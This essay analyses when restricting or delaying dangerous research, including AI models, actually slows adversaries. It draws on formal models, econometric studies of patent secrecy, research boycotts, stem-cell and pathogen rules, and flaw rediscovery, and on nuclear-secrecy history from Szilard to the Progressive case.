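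Better security against theft adds only two months of delay while the rival is still likely to publish, but ten months if the rival agrees to hold back. A restriction is therefore worth more when other restrictions have already closed the easier routes, and a laboratory acting alone may see little benefit from expensive precautions.

The calculation also assumes that the adversary does not respond. If closing the rival's release led the adversary to put more effort into theft, doubling the theft rate to 0.4, the wait would be 15 months instead of 20.

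### Who loses more time

Restriction delays defenders as well as adversaries. To compare the two groups, Commey calculates how much access time each can expect while the developer keeps control of the model, discounting later access at a yearly rate r.

A group that finds a substitute at time T has access from then on, which is worth e^(−rT)/r. If the group finds substitutes at a constant rate s, the average value of e^(−rT) is s/(s + r). Its expected access is therefore:

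s / [r(s + r)]

This value always rises with s. Under restriction, adversaries therefore have access for longer than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. Immediate publication would remove this advantage if both groups could use the weights at once.

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives expected waits of about 13 and 17 months. Defenders would still find one first about 42 percent of the time.

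The result only compares the two groups with each other, so it does not show that the developer should publish whenever adversaries are faster. With these rates, restriction still keeps the model from sophisticated adversaries for about a year, and that delay may prevent serious harm.

The comparison also leaves out opportunistic misusers. After one year of restriction, about 39 percent of sophisticated adversaries, 50 percent of defenders and nearly all opportunists would still lack a substitute. Publishing at the start would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries, but it would help an even larger share of opportunists. Access may also be more useful to one group than to another. Commey gives a case where adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet publication still adds more to adversaries' capability than to defenders' because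 the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense.

Publication is also hard to reverse. In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that faster adversaries always strengthen the case for publication, and that publication may become the better choice above a certain speed. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible harm is bad enough, no such speed exists. The case for restriction is weakest when a hostile state already has an equivalent AI model. Restriction then does not reduce that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, although it could still keep the AI model from less capable attackers.

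### Whether defenders can use a head start

A developer might try to help defenders by giving some of them the model before publishing it. This succeeds, in Commey's model, only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate a, and the window lasts w years, the chance of success is:

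m/(m + a) × [1 − e^(−(m + a)w)]

The first part is the chance that defenders would win with unlimited time. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline sets m at 2.5 and a at 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average. A three-month window then has a 42 percent chance of success, a six-month window 60 percent and a one-year window 70 percent. An unlimited window would raise the chance only to 72 percent, because adversaries sometimes win however long it lasts. If defenders worked twice as fast, the one-year chance would rise to 84 percent.

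The window helps very little if defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. In Commey's example, with a deployment rate of 0.5 and an adversary rate of 4, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer one would barely improve on that.

The formula leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders. If leaks gave adversaries another route at a rate of 1 per year, the baseline chance for a one-year window would fall from 70 to 56 percent. Inviting more defenders may protect more systems, but each one could also disclose the model, as in the unilateralist's curse.

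### Assumed rates and other weak points

All these percentages depend on rates that Commey assumed and nobody has measured. Commey calls them illustrative and lists several quantities researchers would need to measure, including how quickly each group finds substitutes, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers only a public release would enable. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, which a later section covers, don't supply these rates, because a comparable model may exist long before a small hospital can run it.

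The choice of values strongly affects which policy looks best. With the baseline values, the best option is a head start of about 21 months, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of values. Controlled access was best in 18 percent of them, but this fell to 8 percent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 percent with wider ones. These percentages only count combinations, so they don't measure how likely controlled access is to be the best policy in practice.

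The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because one event can give both groups access at once. If a foreign company publishes a comparable model, adversaries and defenders may both download it that day. If such a release accounts for 0.6 of both baseline rates, the two groups would gain access together 57 percent of the time, adversaries would be first 33 percent of the time, and defenders would be first 10 percent of the time. The rule about average access time still holds, because it depends only on each group's total rate. But adversaries would have the capability to themselves for much less time than a model that assumes independence would suggest.

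A constant rate also implies that a team two years into a project is no closer to success than one starting today. This may suit theft, which could happen at any time, but it describes research poorly, because knowledge accumulates and computing gets cheaper. Consider two projects with the same average wait of one year. With a constant rate, the chance of success within three months is 22 percent. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is only 5 percent. Within two years, the chance is 86 percent with the constant rate and 96 percent with the rising one. If the rate of rediscovery rises in this way, a short restriction is safer than Commey's model implies and a long one is more likely to fail.

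### Attackers, defenders and the software analogy

Whether publication makes people safer depends on more than Commey's rates. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and also whether they would notice a publication, understand it and have the other resources needed to use it. Some defensive research can help attackers too, since a description of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

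The same questions apply to defenders, but publication also helps them more if it prompts additional people to look for a defence, if an effective one exists, and if people can adopt it cheaply. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. In the 1960s, centrifuge designs would have helped a country make bomb material but would not have helped its neighbour build a better shelter.

Software flaws are much easier to fix, because a patch can remove the flaw completely and automatic updates can deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, so secrecy may not protect users for long. Both facts support the custom of warning the software's maker privately and publishing later. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how people on both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed from this custom. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and one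 of the people who rebuilt the model criticised the delay of several months, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month.

The custom may not suit AI systems that exploit ordinary human behaviour. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Detecting fake voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine calls. Attackers can also adapt. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles that got past a detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector was retrained on many new examples.

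Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they consider only security, and accept that wider benefits could still justify publication. Their argument is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch what the AI finds. But Commey points out that a patch protects nobody until its makers have tested it and users have installed it. If an AI found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, early disclosure would lose much of the advantage that made it reasonable.

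In Commey's model, withholding research is less useful when a competitor is likely to release it. Shevlane and Dafoe, who want one rule for the whole field, would leave that likelihood out of the decision. Commey's approach seems better for a laboratory that can't influence its rivals, but a government or conference setting a common rule should not treat those rivals' behaviour as fixed.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

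Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, is more concerned with competition between developers than with misuse by outsiders. If every developer can read the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. A leader may then be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. Bostrom imagines a system that, once everything else is finished, needs six more months of work to make it controllable. A leader five months ahead of its nearest rival can't finish that work and stay ahead, but a leader seven months ahead can. A small extra delay from secrecy could therefore matter a great deal when the lead is close to the time the safety work needs, and very little otherwise.

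A close race also makes it harder for developers to accept safety measures that slow a system down. If many developers are near the front, at least one may be willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but competitive pressure adds to the errors of judgement that cause it.

Bostrom's view of openness depends on what is shared. Sharing safety methods seems clearly good to him if it reveals little else, and openness about a developer's goals could build trust. Openness about what systems can do helps society prepare but may intensify the race. Publishing algorithms and code is riskier in the long run, though it speeds up useful applications and makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI.

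Timing matters because old methods eventually spread anyway. If advanced AI is still far off, publishing a method now may not affect who is ahead when it arrives, so Bostrom suggests that a developer could start open and become secretive later. This argument gets weaker as advanced AI gets closer, because a new method has less time to spread on its own. A developer that keeps the option of becoming secretive can't credibly promise to share the final benefits.

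Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and that people who change jobs take ideas with them. A laboratory that bans publication may therefore lose some of the researchers who know its unpublished methods.

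## Statistical studies of secrecy, research bans and rediscovery

The models above depend on assumed rates. A restriction's actual effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same field would have developed without it. Economists usually look for a comparison group of similar research that the restriction did not affect. If the two groups developed alike before the restriction and differently afterwards, the restriction probably caused the difference, unless something else affected only one group.

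Only one of the comparisons below concerns a ban on disclosure. The others concern a scientific boycott, a funding rule and laws on dangerous germs, which kept researchers from knowledge, money or materials. They are still useful because researchers can get around such barriers in much the same ways as a publication ban.

### Whether secret inventions stayed hidden

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office forbid inventors to disclose anything that might harm public safety or defence, under a wartime forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act. Any of four agencies could trigger a secrecy order, and the inventor could not appeal. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

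Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified about three-quarters of these orders in archives. Of the applications he found, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared them with other patents from the same period, including about 13,000 that officials had reviewed for secrecy and left open. He excluded the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because officials kept those secret after 1945.

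To test whether the inventions stayed hidden, Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then counted how often other patents and the books in Google's scanned collection used each one. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no differently from words in open ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended, and stayed higher for at least ten years. Use of words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open did not jump.

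This is good evidence that the programme kept inventions out of print, in some cases for about five years. If outsiders had often rediscovered and published the same inventions, the vocabulary should have spread earlier, although a second inventor might have chosen a different word. The patent orders may not be the only cause of the delay, since the government also classified much of its own wartime research. Gross's data, which count words in books, also would not reveal espionage, such as a foreign agent copying a radar design.

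Officials restricted roughly one application in 25 under the wartime programme, but only about one in 5,000 under its modern successor between 2005 and 2015.

### The cost to later research

Secrecy's effect on later inventors is harder to measure, because officials chose to hide important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year, so a simple comparison would make secrecy appear to increase an invention's influence.

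Gross got around this by comparing inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in mid-1945 did so for only a few months. He compared each with open patents from the same technical class and year. Among firms without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and it later faded. These firms' fields seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work to long secrecy before other inventors took up the ideas.

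He found no such effect for firms that held wartime research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This arrangement, which resembled managed access, may explain the difference, but contractors also differed from other firms in many other ways.

US patents did not list earlier patents until 1947, which leaves a serious gap in the citation data. Gross therefore repeated the test with words that were new to patent titles, which he could follow through the whole period, and found a similar pattern. Patent examiners supplied most of the citations, so the data show which inventions were closely related rather than who had read which patents.

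Secrecy seems to have delayed sales as well. Gross searched five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical word stems. A typical edition included about 10 percent of the stems from patents that officials had never reviewed, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none from secret patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The data cover only one company in one industry, and other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

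Some firms also stopped patenting in the restricted fields. A firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than one with almost none, after allowing for their pre-war records. For firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 percentage points. Part of the gap remained in the late 1950s. Gross could not tell for certain whether these firms invented less or evaded the secrecy system by not filing. He thinks it more likely that they invented less, because large firms should have responded more strongly if firms had only switched to trade secrets.

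A secrecy order hides one invention, but during the First World War scientists lost touch with the research of whole countries. Allied scientists then organised a boycott of Germany and its former partners that lasted until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the consequences using papers from 160 leading journals and worldwide lists of university scientists.

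They first checked how far the flow of knowledge had slowed, using the arrival dates that Harvard's librarians had stamped on each journal issue. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. A leading French journal never took longer than about two months in the years they checked. The share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the opposing camp's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer work and were not just refusing to cite an enemy.

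To estimate the harm to research, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the other camp's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and coined fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The effects were largest for the most productive scientists.

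The war disrupted research in many other ways, but several checks suggest that this does not explain the result. The result holds among scientists in the same field and the same warring camp, and it holds when chemists, who did the most weapons work, are excluded. Scientists who relied on foreign research did not die at unusual rates. The study can't separate the effect of late journals from that of cancelled conferences and broken friendships, because they all happened together.

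These findings are mildly encouraging for a government that wants to slow a rival, because losing access to the best foreign research did reduce output. But American scientists, who were on the boycotting side, also produced less. The barrier was also incomplete, since German journals still reached Harvard during the war, though after long delays.

### Rules that bind one country

The US limits on stem-cell funding are a better test than either of these cases of how a rule works in one country when researchers elsewhere are free to continue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines and publish any results, but they had to keep that work separate from federally funded research.

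*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells, separating American from foreign authors. It compared them with papers citing 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but it faced no special rule. The comparison made it possible to separate the effect of the policy from the general growth of science abroad.

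US follow-on work on stem cells fell sharply relative to foreign work and then recovered:

| Period | US output relative to foreign output, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 percent lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59 percent lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29 percent lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Two groups did better than the rest. Output at the top 25 US universities fell in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely. The shortfall there averaged about 33 percent, against 46 percent at other American institutions, which recovered only partly. Interviews suggested that rich universities had replaced federal money with private donations. Harvard, for instance, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began. The second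 group was Americans who worked with foreign partners. Their output of papers with those partners fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while the output of all-American teams fell much further.

Some researchers may also have switched from human embryonic stem cells to adult or animal stem cells. When Furman and colleagues used research on these other cells as the comparison, the gap was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories could switch easily, so the policy probably affected both groups. A similar problem could arise in AI if researchers responded to a ban on one method by working on a closely related one.

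The study is weaker as evidence that research moved abroad. It measures US output relative to foreign output and could not estimate the effect on any particular foreign country. It would also miss a new line of research that did not build on the 16 original papers. The decline began in 2001, and the policy did not exist for much of that year, so uncertainty after the 2000 election may explain some of the decline.

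The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a bioterrorism law of 2002 tightened American restrictions on who could possess and handle "select agents", germs and toxins that the government lists as potential weapons. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined publications on two of these agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium not on the list, as a control.

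Contrary to many predictions, research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002. More authors entered the field, more organisations worked together, and a few large institutions did not come to dominate it. Americans wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but such collaboration shrank in anthrax work that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The reason is unclear, but researchers may have become cautious even about work that the rules barely touched. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

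The largest apparent harm was financial. Dias and colleagues found that each paper on these agents cost roughly two to five times as much after the laws. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and 3 afterwards.

The laws may not have caused all of this increase. The US government greatly expanded biodefence spending after the anthrax letters of 2001, though new money often pays for buildings and training long before it leads to papers. This funding could also have offset a drop in output that the laws would otherwise have caused. The number of papers also doesn't measure whether the rules made people safer, since more papers do not necessarily mean better vaccines. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning by Casadevall and Relman that controls on pathogens could hinder research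 on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Rediscovery is hard to measure in most sciences because two papers rarely contain exactly the same result. It is easier to measure for software flaws, because two people can report the same error in the same program. Even so, two studies from 2017 reached very different estimates.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 20 percent within 90 days.

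*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines a private collection of 207 programs that exploit software flaws. The makers of the affected software did not know about these flaws when the collection's holders acquired them. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1 percent of a typical stockpile after 90 days and about 5.7 percent after a year. The average flaw in the collection remained usable for almost seven years.

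Much of the difference comes from the data each team used. Herr and colleagues used software makers' records, which include private reports. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. They would have missed a rediscovery by a foreign intelligence service that kept quiet, so their figure probably underestimates how many other people knew.

The flaws were also different. Many testers search popular browsers and phones at the same time, often with similar automated tools and in the hope of a reward, so they tend to find the same errors. Holders of a private stockpile have reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find. But makers' records can understate rediscovery, because the maker usually repairs a flaw soon after the first report and later testers cannot find it.

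The higher estimate is probably the better guide for a researcher who wants to delay a paper until the maker has released a fix. The lower one fits a government agency that keeps a carefully chosen flaw for its own use. An agency holding 100 flaws for a year might expect outsiders to disclose about six of them, but it would not know how many more its rivals had secretly found.

Both datasets predate AI systems that find flaws in large numbers, so neither rate can safely be applied to 2026. If many people run the same AI model on the same program, they may find the same flaws within days. But if a program contains many flaws and different models search it in different ways, the overlap could be small. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and two models each find 100 of them. They will share about ten if each finds a random selection, but all 100 if both find the easiest ones.

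Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is a reason not to rely on the old rediscovery rates. For most of those 27 years, anyone judging by the human record would have thought that nobody was about to find the flaw. Once one laboratory has a model that can find such a flaw, others may soon have one too. To produce an up-to-date estimate, software makers would need to record which reports came from AI systems, which models were used, and how many reports described the same flaw.

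### Where rejected papers go

Studies of ordinary manuscripts give a rough base rate for how often a paper that one journal turns down appears in another.

Calcagno, Demoinet, Gollner and colleagues (2012), in *Flows of Research Manuscripts Among Scientific Journals Reveal Hidden Submission Patterns*, asked researchers where they had first submitted about 80,000 papers that were eventually published in 923 biology journals. About a quarter of the papers had first been submitted to a different journal. The survey left out manuscripts that were never published, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of rejected papers that eventually appear.

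To find the share of rejected papers that are published elsewhere, researchers have to start with the rejections. In *The Fate of Manuscripts Rejected by a General Medical Journal*, Ray, Berkwits and Davidoff (2000) followed 350 papers that one medical journal had rejected. Other journals eventually published 69 percent of them, after about 18 months on average. An ordinary rejection by a single journal therefore delays most papers and keeps a minority out of the journals.

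Preprint servers have since removed much of that delay. Abdill and Blekhman (2019), in *Tracking the Popularity and Outcomes of All bioRxiv Preprints*, found that about two-thirds of the papers posted to the biology server bioRxiv before 2017 later appeared in a journal, typically after 166 days. Readers could see those papers months before journal publication, and could also see the third that had not appeared in a journal.

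Editors reject most ordinary papers because they find them weak, dull or unsuited to the journal, but they might reject a dangerous paper over security concerns. Other editors could share those concerns, making the paper harder to place, or the controversy could make another journal more eager to publish it. Authors also revise between submissions, so a paper that appears elsewhere may no longer contain the details that worried the first editor.

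### Delay, displacement abroad and cost

The longest well-documented delay comes from the wartime patent programme, which was backed by prison sentences and run through an office that every patent applicant had to use. The inventions became public when the government released them, and there is little evidence that rediscovery prompted the release. The stem-cell rule restricted research much less because it blocked only one source of money. American output recovered within about six years, and foreign researchers were free to continue throughout. AI research is closer to the stem-cell case, since companies pay for much of it and authors can publish without a central office's permission.

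None of these studies measures how long a restriction delays someone who wants to do harm. Gross measured public use of new words, and Furman and colleagues measured published research. A state or criminal group might have learned the same things much earlier through theft, or much later because it lacked the skill to use a paper.

The evidence that restrictions push researchers abroad is weaker than the evidence that researchers find some way around them. Some American stem-cell scientists kept publishing with foreign partners, but many others stayed at home and changed their source of funding. The select-agent laws did not drive American researchers out of the field in large numbers. Moving to another country is expensive, and a scientist who can find a donor or a permitted substitute has little reason to do it. A criminal ban on the research itself would remove those domestic alternatives,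 so it might push more people abroad than either of these rules did.

Legitimate research clearly suffered in the patent, boycott and stem-cell cases, and may have become less efficient in the pathogen case. Smaller firms and less wealthy universities usually had the most trouble adapting to national rules. Large firms and elite universities have more money and better foreign contacts, so they can often continue work that a smaller group has to abandon. A mild national restriction may therefore fail to stop the most capable groups, which may also be the most likely to produce a dangerous result.

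## Nuclear physics, 1939 to 1979

A case history can show how a particular restriction worked and how people got around it, but not how often restrictions succeed, because failures tend to be famous and successes leave few traces. A newspaper that defies the government leaves headlines and court records, while an author who quietly agrees to wait may leave only some old letters. In APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), a journal editor describes finding such letters in a box that had once sat in a colleague's basement. Nuclear physics has well-documented cases of both failures and successes, but historians can only study the successes that someone later revealed.

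### Szilard's plan and Joliot's refusal

Scientists discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, saw that each split might release neutrons that would split further nuclei. The resulting chain reaction could power a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, to say he might send a cable proposing secrecy.

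No cable followed for weeks, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot that February but did not mention secrecy. In March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently and had just asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

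Fermi thought the French paper left nothing to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought continued American silence would put pressure on Joliot, since the Americans could read French results without sharing their own.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

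Joliot refused because he believed in open science, and his group did not expect everyone to honour a pact proposed by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Secrecy already seemed too late, because an American news release had wrongly claimed that physicists in Washington had announced the same finding.

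The Columbia group then published too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and many physicists began to take chain reactions seriously. Weart credits this paper with setting off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse. The French were too optimistic about the effects of publishing, but they also doubted that their rivals would keep quiet. Weart suggests they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

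### How the journals held papers back

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld one of his own papers on reactors. When he asked a US government committee to act that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, and became chairman of the committee's subcommittee on uranium. In an interview with Weart for *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

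According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's account of the atomic bomb project, editors who doubted whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit. He usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editors what the group had decided. The journals published papers judged harmless, and only a limited number of researchers could read the sensitive ones. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This made withholding work easier for young physicists who still needed to make a name. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying them.

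On 15 June 1940, just as Breit was setting up the system, *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on the production of a new element, neptunium. They had not realised that producing neptunium was the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Louis Turner at Princeton had predicted the later steps, but Szilard had persuaded him to delay his paper. Protests about the neptunium letter from physicists as far away as Britain helped Breit win support.

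The system did hold back two letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues on the discovery of plutonium. *Physical Review* received them in January and March 1941 and printed them in April 1946. They were among 18 papers that its editor, John Tate, released after the war. Tate sought advice from Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman thought the authors and editor had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that doing so would be prudent because the Espionage Act might apply. Tate thought the letters contained nothing that the government had not already indicated in Smyth's account.

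Smyth called the arrangement "very successful" and praised the scientists' complete cooperation. His account was official, but the five-year delay of the plutonium letters supports it. He also noted that most American physicists soon went into war work, after which Breit's committee received almost no papers, so the committee did not have to restrain a large independent field for long.

### A missing number

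The best evidence that this secrecy affected a rival concerns carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi objected strongly to keeping the result secret, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to do so.

German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen. They never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Two members of Joliot's group, who had fled to Britain, made a similar mistake, but because they were on the Allied side, they could eventually check their result against Fermi's.

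This comparison makes it plausible that withholding one number delayed the German project by years. It doesn't show that Germany would otherwise have built a bomb, since the Germans would still have been far from one even with a working reactor. Secrecy about carbon also worsened their shortage of material by leaving them dependent on deuterium.

### What Flerov read in the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, found that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on a weapon and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article.

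The silence was easy to notice. Time reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. The Americans revealed how important they thought the subject was by withholding nearly everything on it.

Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet bomb project by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* credits intelligence reports on British and American work with changing the Kremlin's view, beginning shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, says Soviet scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

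In February 1941 another Soviet physicist, V.A. Maslov, asked the defence commissar to organise military work on atomic energy, relying largely on research published abroad (Maslov, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet physicists therefore had the basic science before journals stopped publishing on the subject, and Flerov inferred from the silence that other countries were taking it seriously.

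### The Smyth Report and the Philadelphia physicists

The US government issued the Smyth Report on the atomic bomb project three days after bombing Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy* that officials wanted to satisfy journalists and physicists, and to show the project's scientists what they could safely discuss. Smyth barely mentioned plutonium chemistry and was deliberately vague about bomb design.

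In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb tried to fill the gaps in the Smyth Report, the US government's published account of the project. They used the report and pre-war papers to write a book, partly to prove that secrecy was futile. One chapter included a design idea that was still classified. A government official accused them of having seen secret reports, but the production figure that made him suspicious came from a newspaper, and the supposedly secret word for the design was in an ordinary dictionary.

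Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised the War Department not to comment on the manuscript, because marking the dangerous passages would confirm that the authors had guessed correctly. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, still insisted on removing the section on bomb design, and the authors agreed. The book finally appeared in 1948, when much of it was out of date, and attracted almost no attention.

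The restriction therefore kept the section out of print, although the authors had already sent out 30 or 40 copies of the draft or seminar notes. The restriction did not keep the idea from the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained it during the war. The United States declassified the idea only in 1951, to use it as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 while the dispute was under way. The act created the category of restricted data, which is the source of the "born secret" reading. Wellerstein notes that the law was vague about whether the category covered work by private citizens, and few people tested it. In the 1970s several students worked out bomb designs from published sources to argue for tighter control of nuclear material, but they all agreed to censor themselves.

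### The Progressive case

In 1979 the left-wing magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They said parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

Morland said that all his information came from public sources. The government replied that some of it was new, and that even public facts could become secret when someone combined them. The second argument relied on what Ovadya and Whittlestone later called the composition problem. In the affidavits in *THE UNITED STATES VS. THE PROGRESSIVE*, one expert thought that the article would save a country substantial time and resources, while another found nothing in it beyond well-known physics.

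On 26 March Judge Warren barred the magazine from publishing the disputed technical material while the case continued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and that even delaying such a weapon was valuable. He reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case partly because Congress had specifically restricted nuclear data.

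The injunction bound *The Progressive* and the people connected with it, but not other researchers. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own article on hydrogen bombs. In a recording from MPR (1979), the editor of *The Progressive* says the injunction prevented him from saying whether the reporter's article was accurate.

Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources of the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator. The Madison *Press Connection*, which had a circulation of 11,398 according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*, printed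 his letter on 16 September.

The next day, the government stopped trying to block publication. It also asked to lift a restraining order against Berkeley's student newspaper, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, about eight months after the first court order.

Rediscovery explains part of this failure, but officials also suspected a leak. *H-BOMB SCIENTISTS SUSPECTED OF LEAKS*, a newspaper report from the time, describes their concern that someone had disclosed the government's secret court filings. The lawsuit may also have contributed by showing hobbyists that Morland was close to the truth. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review in Physics Today, raises the question of whether the government leaked its own secret by trying to suppress it.

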